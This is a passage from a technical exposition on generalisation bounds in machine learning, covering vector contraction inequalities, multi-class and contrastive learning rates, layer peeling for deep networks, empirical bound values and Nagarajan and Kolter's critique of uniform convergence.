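E[ sup over f of Σᵢ σᵢφ(f(xᵢ)) ] ≤ C · L · E[ sup over f of ‖Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ)‖ ],

and disproved it. Take n inputs that are orthogonal to each other and have length 1. The models are all linear maps that never lengthen a vector, and φ is the length of the output, which is 1-Lipschitz.

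For any sign pattern, some map in the class keeps the inputs with sign +1 and sends the others to zero. The signed sum of its output lengths is the number of positive signs, which is n/2 on average. On the right side, the maps never lengthen a vector, so the image of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ has length at most √n. The conjecture therefore requires C to be at least √n/2, which is 50 for 10,000 examples and grows without limit as n increases.

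The example works because φ discards direction. The vector sum of the orthogonal outputs has length √n, but their lengths add up to n. Maurer's inequality still holds, though its right side is far too large. With n outputs, the right side is about 1.2·n^1.5, which is 1.2 million for n = 10,000, while the true value is 5,000.

### How the bound grows with the number of classes

Suppose the k-th score is ⟨w_k, x⟩, inputs have length at most 1, and the loss is the ramp loss of the margin. Changing each score by at most ε changes the margin by at most 2ε, so the loss is 2/θ-Lipschitz with respect to the largest change in any score. It is √2/θ-Lipschitz with respect to Euclidean distance. The weights may have a shared limit, ‖w₁‖² + … + ‖w_K‖² ≤ B², as is typical in multi-class support vector machines, or separate limits, ‖w_k‖ ≤ B for every k.

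To use the sum rule, we first cap the margin at θ, which doesn't change the ramp loss. The capped margin is s_y minus the maximum of all K scores, with θ subtracted from the correct class's score only inside the maximum. The maximum rule bounds the complexity of that maximum by K·B/√n, because each w_k could have length B on its own. Under the shared limit, the scores of the correct classes add only B/√n. Scalar contraction then gives (K + 1)·B/(θ√n).

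Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, explain why this is loose. The rule takes a separate supremum for each class, as if all K weight vectors could have length B at once, but the shared limit allows only one of them to have that length. Maurer's inequality instead allows a single supremum over all the weights, subject to the shared limit. The best weights for given signs are proportional to the K signed sums of the inputs, whose combined length is at most √(Kn) on average. The bound is therefore 2√K·B/(θ√n).

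With B = 10, θ = 1, 100 classes and a million examples, the sum rule gives a complexity term of 2.02 in the generalisation theorem, and Maurer's inequality gives 0.40.

A stronger restriction on the weights, that the lengths ‖w₁‖, …, ‖w_K‖ add up to at most B, reduces the dependence on K further. The best choice then puts all the weight on the class with the longest signed sum. The longest of the K sums has average length at most √n·(1 + √(2 ln K)), so K enters only through √(ln K), and the complexity term in the example falls to 0.16. Lei's group had already found both the square-root and the logarithmic dependence in *Multi-class SVMs* (2015), by the Gaussian route. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar quantity, multiple Rademacher complexity, which has a separate sequence of signs for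 each output and takes the largest of the resulting sums instead of adding them.

When each w_k has its own limit, Maurer's inequality is no better than the sum rule. We can choose each w_k independently, so the right side of the inequality is exactly the sum of the K individual complexities, and the bound is 2K·B/(θ√n).

### Losses that depend on the largest change

The margin loss changes little when many scores move slightly, and Euclidean distance ignores this. If all 100 scores move by 0.01, the Euclidean distance is 0.1, but the margin moves by at most 0.02. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, made use of this. If each φᵢ is L-Lipschitz with respect to the largest change in any output, then the complexity of the losses is at most

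C · L · √K · (largest complexity of a single output) · (a power of ln n slightly above 3/2).

Their proof follows Srebro and colleagues' approach for smooth losses and uses covers that are accurate on every example. Covering each of the K outputs to within ε also covers the losses to within Lε. The number of combinations is the product of the K covering numbers, so its logarithm is at most K times the logarithm for one output. Dudley's integral takes the square root of this logarithm, so the K outputs contribute a factor of at most √K.

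Unlike the scalar lemma, the theorem requires bounded outputs and losses, leaves the constant C unspecified, and uses the worst-case complexity over all samples of size n on the right-hand side instead of the complexity on the actual sample. Foster and Rakhlin show that the worst case is necessary. Their example has K different inputs, each repeated n/K times. The k-th output is +1 or −1, chosen freely, on the k-th input and 0 on the others, and φ is the maximum of the outputs.

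With n = 10,000 and K = 100, each output is nonzero on only 100 examples, so its complexity on this sample is 0.0008. The losses have complexity 0.040, which is K/2 times as much. A bound with a factor of √K and the complexity on this sample would therefore be false. The worst sample for a single output consists of 10,000 copies of that output's own input and gives complexity 0.0080. The complexity of the losses is √K/2 times as much, so the factor √K is also necessary.

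Maximov and Reshetova (2015), in *Tight Risk Bounds for Multi-Class Margin Classifiers*, had used a similar construction, with one interval of the line for each class, to argue that a bound in terms of the individual classes' average complexities must grow linearly with K. Foster and Rakhlin's √K is consistent with this because their theorem uses worst-case complexity, which is larger than average complexity.

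The improvement matters for K-means clustering, which chooses K centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The centres can be chosen independently, so Maurer's inequality gives a rate of K/√n. Foster and Rakhlin's theorem gives the optimal rate of √(K/n), up to logarithms.

Lei, Dogan and colleagues went further for linear models by joining the K weight vectors into one long vector, so that the K scores on n examples become the values of a single linear function on nK inputs. The logarithm of the covering number of the class of such functions grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, so under the shared limit K appears only inside a logarithm.

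| Route | Separate limits | Shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | K | K |
| Separate sign for every output | K | √K |
| Largest change, outputs covered separately | √K | √K |
| Largest change, all nK scores covered together | √K | ln K |

The table shows how the bounds grow with K but omits constants and, in the last two rows, powers of ln n, which greatly affect the size of the bounds. In the example with 100 classes and a million examples, Lei, Dogan and colleagues' explicit constants give a complexity term of about 120, compared with 0.40 from Maurer's inequality. Their bound becomes smaller than the one from Maurer's inequality only at about 30 million classes, where both are vacuous.

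### Newer results on many outputs

The factor √K is unavoidable for a general loss that is Lipschitz only in Euclidean distance. Schliserman and Koren (2025), in *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification*, report that their earlier *Complexity of Vector-valued Prediction* (2024) established a lower bound that matches Maurer's upper bound. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) removes K altogether by bounding the number of examples needed for accuracy ε independently of size, but the bound is exponential in B²/ε². With B = 1 and ε = 0.1 the exponent is of order 100, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

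Schliserman and Koren (2025) study how the bound depends on K when the loss is smooth. They consider linear classifiers trained by gradient descent from zero, on data that some classifier separates with margin γ. The loss is a function, called the template, of the K − 1 differences between the correct score and the others. If the template is smooth with respect to the largest change in any difference, and the loss decays exponentially, the expected loss after enough steps is of order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms of K and n. Cross-entropy has such a template. If the template is smooth only in Euclidean distance, the bound grows linearly with K, and they prove that the expected loss does grow this fast for some losses of this kind.

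*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) also uses the largest-change route. It studies networks that add numbers modulo p and treats each of the p possible answers as a class.

A loss can have many inputs even without many classes. In contrastive learning, a model learns a representation that places two related items, such as two pictures of dogs, close together and k unrelated items, the negatives, further away, so the loss depends on k comparisons. Arora and colleagues (2019) gave a bound that grows linearly with k. For a well-known system with 65,536 negatives, the bound requires at least 4.3 billion training examples for every feature in the representation. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reduced the dependence on k to √k with Maurer's inequality and to a logarithm with covers of all the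 comparisons.

That analysis assumes independent groups of items, but in practice people build many overlapping groups from one labelled collection. Nong and Ledent (2026) drop this assumption in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*. They show that the required number of labelled items is proportional to k/(1 − τ)², where τ is the probability that at least one of k randomly drawn negatives belongs to the same class as the related pair. With 10,000 equally common classes and k = 100, τ is about 1%, so this factor is roughly 100. The corresponding factor in an earlier analysis was the inverse probability of the rarest class, which is 10,000 here.

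### Peeling off one layer

In a neural network the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Consider a network with D layers,

f(x) = W_D φ(W_{D−1} φ( … φ(W₁x))),

where the W's are weight matrices, the last one has a single row, and φ is the ReLU, φ(t) = max(0, t), applied to each entry. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let M_j be a limit on the Frobenius norm of W_j, let M be the product M₁ · … · M_D, and let inputs have length at most 1.

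The standard method, called peeling, removes the layers from the output downwards. Let V be the matrix W_{D−1}, and let g(x) be the vector it multiplies.

1. Take out the last layer's weights. For fixed signs, the best choice of W_D points in the direction of the vector Σᵢ σᵢφ(Vg(xᵢ)), so the supremum is M_D times the length of that vector.
2. Reduce V to one row. Because φ(ct) = cφ(t) for c ≥ 0, each row's contribution to the squared length is proportional to the row's own squared length. The best V therefore puts everything into a single row. This leaves M_{D−1} times the supremum of |Σᵢ σᵢφ(⟨v, g(xᵢ)⟩)| over vectors v of length 1.
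3. Apply contraction. The ReLU is 1-Lipschitz and zero at zero, so the absolute form of the lemma removes φ at the price of a factor of 2. The best v then turns the expression into the length of Σᵢ σᵢg(xᵢ).

This is again the length of a signed sum, one layer further down, so steps 2 and 3 repeat. After D − 1 activations only ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ is left, which averages at most √n. The complexity of the class is therefore at most

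2^(D−1) · M / √n.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved a more general form of this bound that covers other norms. With ten layers, M = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 5.1, which is vacuous because the outputs of such a network lie between −1 and 1. The same formula gives 0.01 for a linear model.

The factor 2 appears because step 1 produces a length, which puts an absolute value around the sum, and the one-sided lemma doesn't apply directly to absolute values. The 2 isn't needed if the activation satisfies φ(−t) = −φ(t), as the hyperbolic tangent does. Replacing v by −v then flips the sign of the whole sum, so the absolute value is redundant and the one-sided lemma applies.

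Neyshabur and colleagues use this in a network where the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to at most μ. Their bound is μᴰ·√(2 ln(2p)/n) for p input features between −1 and 1. Their proof uses contraction to remove the activations and Massart's lemma to handle the bottom layer, where the supremum is a maximum over the p features and their negatives.

For the ReLU, we can lower the factor per layer from 2 to 1.5, because max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2 and only the |t|/2 term needs the absolute form. The product of these factors still grows exponentially with depth.

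### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way to keep the factor 2 without letting it multiply the bound. They begin as in the proof of Massart's lemma, by bounding exp(λnR), where R is the complexity, by the average of an exponential, and then they peel the layers inside that exponential. Removing the absolute value at one layer uses exp(|z|) ≤ exp(z) + exp(−z), which at most doubles the average. After all the layers,

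exp(λnR) ≤ 2ᴰ · E[ exp(λM‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖) ].

Flipping one sign changes the length of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ by at most 2, so the argument behind McDiarmid's inequality bounds the average on the right by exp(λM√n + λ²M²n/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

nR ≤ (D ln 2)/λ + λM²n/2 + M√n.

The first two terms are those of Massart's proof, with 2ᴰ in place of the number of vectors N and M√n in place of the largest length r. The best λ gives

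R ≤ M · (√(2D ln 2) + 1) / √n.

With M = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.047 instead of 5.1 for ten layers, and 0.13 for 100 layers. Golowich and colleagues note that the argument also works for networks with several outputs, and Lei and colleagues adapt it to that case in their 2023 work on contrastive learning.

Golowich and colleagues also remove the depth from the bound under an extra condition. Let Γ be a lower limit on the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If M/Γ is not too large, at least one of the first r matrices must be close to a matrix of rank 1, which passes on only a single number. Replacing it with that rank-1 matrix barely changes the network, which then behaves like a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable. For constant M and Γ, the resulting bound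 is of order n^(−1/4) up to logarithms, whatever the depth. It improves on √(D/n) only if D exceeds about √n, which is 100 layers for 10,000 examples.

### The product of the norms

M remains in all these bounds, and it can be enormous. If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, M is 1,024 for ten layers and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Limiting the total squared size of all the weights doesn't help in general. If the total is μ², splitting it evenly across the D layers gives M = (μ/√D)ᴰ, and Neyshabur and colleagues show that an exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable under limits of this kind.

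A better proof cannot remove the product from a bound on the whole class, because the class contains thin networks that pass a single number from layer to layer and compute M·φ(⟨u, x⟩) for some vector u of length 1. On n orthogonal inputs of length 1, the best u for given signs spreads its weight evenly over the inputs with sign +1, so these networks have a complexity of about 0.71·M/√n. For ten layers the upper bound of Golowich and colleagues is 4.7·M/√n, which is at most about seven times too large on such inputs. When a bound is very large, most of the excess must therefore come from the choice of class rather than from the proof.

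The size of the bound depends on which norm is used for the weight matrices. A 100 × 100 orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10. For a network with nine such layers and a final row of length 1, the product of Frobenius norms is a billion, while the product of spectral norms is 1. However, Golowich and colleagues prove that if only the spectral norms are bounded, the network class has a Rademacher complexity lower bound that grows with the square root of the width.

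A 2017 bound by Peter Bartlett and colleagues multiplies the product of the spectral norms by a correction that depends on the lengths of the rows. For these ten layers the correction is about 2,700, so with a million examples the bound is 2.7, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the others, but the number of examples it requires is again exponential.

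Even the product of spectral norms treats the layers as if they could all stretch the same input by their maximum factors. Peeling does this explicitly, since it takes the worst-case weights for one layer, multiplies by that layer's norm, and repeats the step for the next layer. In an actual network, one layer may shrink the directions that another stretches. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. The product of the spectral norms is 4, but the pair shrinks every input to at most 0.2 times its length. With ten such alternating layers, the product is 1,024, but the network shrinks every input to at most 0.00032 times its length.

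A norm-based bound gives this network the same guarantee as one whose layers all stretch the same direction, because both belong to the class. A bound that distinguishes them has to use more information about the trained weights, or about the sizes of the activations on the training data.

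## Bound values measured on trained models

Measuring how far the weights moved during training is one way to use more information about the trained network. Networks start from random weights, and gradient methods often stop close to them. Because the starting weights do not depend on the data, a proof can treat them as fixed and bound only the effect of the movement. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, by Yunwen Lei and Yufeng Xie (April 2026), does this for networks with one hidden layer and evaluates the resulting bound on real networks.

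### Shallow networks

Let w_j be the incoming weights of the j-th hidden neuron, w_j⁰ their initial values, and v_j the weight of that neuron in the output. For a network with m hidden neurons and one output, the bound depends on the path-norm

κ = |v₁|·‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |v_m|·‖w_m − w_m⁰‖.

The proof uses contraction twice. Maurer's inequality removes the loss when the network has several outputs, and with a single output the scalar lemma does the same without the factor √2. The scalar lemma also removes the activation function φ. For the j-th neuron, the proof considers the change in its output, φ(⟨w_j, x⟩) − φ(⟨w_j⁰, x⟩). The second term is fixed, so subtracting it doesn't change the complexity, and contraction then leaves a linear function of w_j − w_j⁰. A concentration argument bounds the remaining maximum over the m neurons with a dependence on m of order √(ln m), much as Massart's lemma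 would.

If all inputs have length 1, the complexity bound multiplies the path-norm by at most (4.24 + c)/√n. Here c is about 7.8 for 64 neurons and 11.5 for 262,144 neurons, so the width has little effect on this factor. A separate term covers the outputs the network could produce by training only the v_j.

Lei and Xie trained some ReLU networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 MNIST images, and others to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The widths ranged from 64 to 262,144 neurons for the digits and from 64 to 131,072 for the photographs. The widest network had about 20,000 weights per training image. They used the ramp loss with θ = 1.

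The new bound was evaluated with all its constants, alongside seven earlier bounds and one based on the ordinary path-norm, which measures weights from zero. Only the new bound stayed below 1 in every setting. The ordinary path-norm is large because it includes the random initial weights. If each initial weight vector w_j⁰ has length √2 and each v_j has size 1/√m, the ordinary path-norm is √(2m) before training starts, or about 720 for the widest network, while κ is zero.

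A value below 1 is still a weak guarantee. The formula bounds the generalisation gap, so a bound on the error must also include the training ramp loss, and tossing a coin gives an error of 1/2 on these tasks. Lei and Xie compare their bound with other bounds and not with test error. Training stopped once the training error fell below 10%, or after 20 passes through the digits and 50 through the photographs, which also favours small movements. On the digits, one term of the formula is 0.074·(κ + 1), so the bound can be below 1 only if κ is less than about 12.5.

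Some of the remaining looseness may come from the proof. For ReLU networks with one output, Lei and Xie prove a lower bound on the complexity of a class that limits the total distance from initialisation and the length of the output weights. The lower bound has the same form as their upper bound, apart from a logarithm of the width. At the largest width, the terms that grow with distance in the two bounds differ by a factor of up to about 89, provided the distance limit is much larger than the length of the shortest initial weight vector.

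### Deep networks

The bounds are far worse for deep networks. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, evaluated several bounds on a convolutional network for all ten MNIST digits and on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, for CIFAR-10. All the bounds hold with 99% probability, and the values are averages over five runs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
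| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Partition-based bound | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Comparison with a compressed model | 3.45% | 35.1% |
| Comparison with a model trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.4% |

The norm-based bound from a 2023 paper by Tomer Galanti and colleagues exceeds the test error on CIFAR-10 by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Bazinet and colleagues attribute such large values to the cross-entropy loss, which training can keep lowering by enlarging the weights. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) points out that norm-based bounds can also be anti-correlated with performance, meaning that networks with smaller bounds tend to have larger errors.

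*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives the partition-based bound, which divides the input space into regions and does not depend on weight norms. The bound is below 100%, but guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, and the bound is nearly the same for the easy task and the harder one.

The last two rows come from a different approach. Let f be the trained network and h a comparison model that is simple enough to have a good bound. If f is wrong on an example, then either h is wrong too or f and h disagree. Therefore

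error of f ≤ error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Estimating the disagreement between the compressed model and ResNet18 takes new examples but no labels. On CIFAR-10, the compressed model has a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%, and the disagreement adds another 15 percentage points.

These bounds certify a network without explaining why it generalises. The best comparison model is trained on a random subset of the data, and its own guarantee comes from its error on the examples left out, which is a test on held-out data. If the roughly 10,000 images set aside for measuring disagreement had labels, testing f on them directly would give tighter bounds than any comparison, about 0.7% for MNIST and 6.4% for CIFAR-10.

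For a Lipschitz loss, Bazinet and colleagues multiply the disagreement between the two models' predicted probabilities by the Lipschitz constant. Cross-entropy is so steep that this constant makes the bound vacuous, so they use the flatter Huber loss for language models trained to classify reviews. For a classifier built on GPT-2, the bound on the Huber loss is 0.152, compared with a test loss of 0.010 and a maximum possible loss of 0.18.

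*On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) extends the contraction lemma to vector-valued layers and reports non-vacuous bounds for convolutional networks that sort MNIST images into a few classes. For ReLU networks, the bound depends on depth only through a product of layer norms. It also grows with the number of classes K, because the complexity of the margins is at most 2K times that of the scores. With 784 pixels, 60,000 images and a norm product of 1, the bound is at best 0.46 for two classes and 2.3 for ten.

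However, the proof has gaps. The contraction lemmas hold for one fixed activation function, but the peeling step applies them to a supremum over a family of Lipschitz activations, which can be larger than the value for any single activation. Truong also treats the sign function as 1-Lipschitz, although it jumps at zero. The reported values are not guarantees until the peeling step is repaired.

### Random labels

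Much of this work responds to a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts, they showed that deep networks used in practice can easily fit random data. For yes-or-no labels, testing how well a class fits random labels directly measures its Rademacher complexity, because a class that can fit every random labelling perfectly has complexity 1.

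One set of random labels is almost enough to show this. By McDiarmid's inequality, the value from one draw with 50,000 examples exceeds the average by more than 0.014 with probability at most 1%. If the network reaches zero error on that draw, the complexity is at least 0.986 with 99% confidence.

The result rules out any useful bound that depends only on the network's architecture and the sample size. Such a bound must also hold for uniformly random binary labels, where the training error can be 0 while the true error is 1/2. Yet the same architecture generalises well when trained on real labels. Researchers therefore turned to smaller classes, particularly networks whose weights stay within some limit that seems to hold after training on real data.

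### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether bounds of this kind fall with the test error as the number of training examples, n, grows. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training points had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but two norm-based bounds, from Bartlett et al. and Neyshabur et al., grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the test error by a factor of 3.3 and raise the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6.

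The bounds have √n in the denominator, but the numerator, which depends on the weights, grew faster than √n. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The bounds scaled better with n when training used larger batches.

In their experiments on a newer bound, Lei and Xie varied the width of their networks but kept the sample size fixed, so the results don't show how the path-norm changes with n. If it also grew like n^0.4, their bound would shrink only like n^(−0.1), and halving the bound would take about 1,000 times as much data.

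### Failure on the models that training reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of class could solve the problem. The smallest usable class contains only the models that training returns once a small fraction δ of unlikely samples is excluded. They constructed a case in which every model in this class has a tiny true error, yet uniform convergence still gives a vacuous bound.

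Each input in the example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is a D-dimensional Gaussian vector of length about √32 ≈ 5.7, independent of the label. The model is a linear classifier trained with one gradient step from zero. This step sets the signal weights to 2nu and the noise weights to the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

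With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal contributes 4n‖u‖² = 4 to the margin on a new example. The noise weights contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, because the new noise vector is nearly orthogonal to all the old ones. The classifier is therefore wrong on about 0.004% of new examples. On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise vector, which adds about 32, so the margin is about 36 and the training error is zero.

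Reversing the noise part of every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a sample S′ with exactly the same distribution as the original sample S. But the classifier trained on S has a margin of about 4 − 32 = −28 on every example in S′, so it gets all of them wrong.

Discarding a fraction δ of the samples can't remove this problem. We must choose them once for all models, and unless δ is large, most samples remain, along with their reversed versions. For a typical sample, the class then contains a model whose true error is 0.004% but whose error on that sample is 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, for δ up to 1/4 and large enough D, the largest gap in the class is at least 1 − ε, although every trained model has a generalisation gap of at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

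The large gap in this example is in the harmless direction, since the model's error on the sample is much higher than its true error. A guarantee against overfitting only needs to bound the gap in the other direction. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their result would not apply to a truly one-sided bound, but argue that existing techniques do not give one. Rademacher complexity does not, because a class and the class of its negatives have the same complexity, so the symmetrisation inequality bounds the expected largest gap in each direction by the same 2Rₙ(F). In the example the harmless gap is close to 1, so 2Rₙ(F) must be close to 1 or larger, and the basic generalisation theorem is vacuous even though it is one-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern the average error of a randomly drawn model, have the same weakness.

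A second example uses a neural network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The inputs lie on two spheres around the origin in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network must tell the spheres apart. As the training sample grows from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error falls roughly like 1/√n. To build the bad sample, Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, which again leaves the distribution unchanged. The trained network misclassified the whole bad sample. This result was observed in trained networks, not proved as in the linear example.

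They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions rarely affect new examples but are enough to make uniform convergence fail.

### Replies

Several replies accept the theorem but dispute how much follows from it. The theorem covers training without explicit regularisation, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats the caveat that uniform convergence may still work if training includes a penalty such as weight decay. The theorem is also consistent with the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* explains that learnability is a requirement on a whole learning problem, and uniform convergence can still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

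Another reply is to bound a different model. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small error and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter considered this and objected that it doesn't fully explain why the original classifier generalises. In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020), Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy answered that it is enough for a related model to belong to a class with a good uniform bound, if we can separately bound the difference between the two models' errors. That difference is easy to bound in the linear example, because the noise weights rarely change the classifier's answer on new inputs. Bazinet and colleagues use the same structure in their comparison bounds, but measure the difference on unlabelled data instead of deriving it.

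Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro proposed a third reply in 2020, which is to take the supremum only over models with zero training error on the sample at hand. When the sample is S′, this excludes the classifier trained on S, because its error on S′ is 100%. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the remaining supremum is tiny simply because every model in the class has a tiny true error. The difficulty is proving that the supremum is small for a class we can describe without already knowing the true errors. The Moreau-envelope theorems do this for linear models, but they need Gaussian inputs.

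So uniform convergence can still help explain generalisation if we apply it to a suitable comparison model or in one direction only. It is less clear whether networks trained on natural data resemble the two examples. The evidence for the conjecture comes from artificial distributions, and the bounds below 1 for shallow networks come from gentle training on easy tasks.

### Which source of looseness an experiment can isolate

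A bound can exceed the true gap because the two lemmas overestimate the complexity, because the class is larger than it needs to be, or because a single bound has to cover every model in the class. We can separate these causes by calculation in the linear example.

The trained weight vector has length 6√n, so the natural class is the set of all linear models with weights up to that length. The ramp loss with θ = 36 gives a training loss close to zero, and the complexity term from the contraction lemma is 2 · 6 · 5.7/36, or about 1.9. The exact complexity of the losses is about 1/2, which gives a term of about 1. This is because the noise vectors are almost orthogonal, so a weight vector of length 6√n can give a score of zero to any half of the examples and a margin above 36 to the rest, which lets the losses match any typical sign pattern. Contraction accounts for the difference between 1.9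 and 1, but the bound would be vacuous even with the exact complexity.

Next, we can replace this class with the models that training reaches. With a small margin such as θ = 1, the term is still at least about 0.98 if we discard 1% of the samples, while the true gap is 0.00004. Nearly all the remaining looseness therefore comes from using one bound for the whole class.

We usually can't calculate the supremum for a neural network, but we can estimate it. We keep the training inputs fixed, draw random signs, and train a network in the class to make the signed average of the losses as large as possible. We repeat this for a few draws and average the results. If the class limits the weights, every network in the experiment must respect the same limit, or the estimate will describe a larger class.

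Training a network gives only a lower estimate of the complexity. The trained network is one member of the class, so its signed average is at most the supremum, and gradient descent may miss a member with a larger signed average. The random-label experiments avoid this problem because a perfect fit gives the largest possible value.

A lower estimate of a class's complexity can prove that the class is too large, but not that the lemmas are loose. Suppose that the lemmas bound the complexity of the losses by 0.45, sampling gives a lower estimate of 0.30, and the measured generalisation gap is 0.02. The generalisation bound includes twice the complexity, so, apart from sampling error, even an exact calculation would leave the bound at 0.60 or more, at least 30 times the measured gap. The bound is then too large because of the class or because one bound is used for all its members. The difference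 between 0.30 and 0.45 could come from slack in the lemmas or from an incomplete search of the class.

To distinguish the last two causes, we need a test like Nagarajan and Kolter's, in which we look for a sample that is as likely as the training sample but that the trained model gets wrong. If most training samples have such a counterpart, no class containing the trained models can give a good two-sided bound. We can check that the counterpart is equally likely only if we know the data distribution, which we do for points on two spheres but not for natural photographs.
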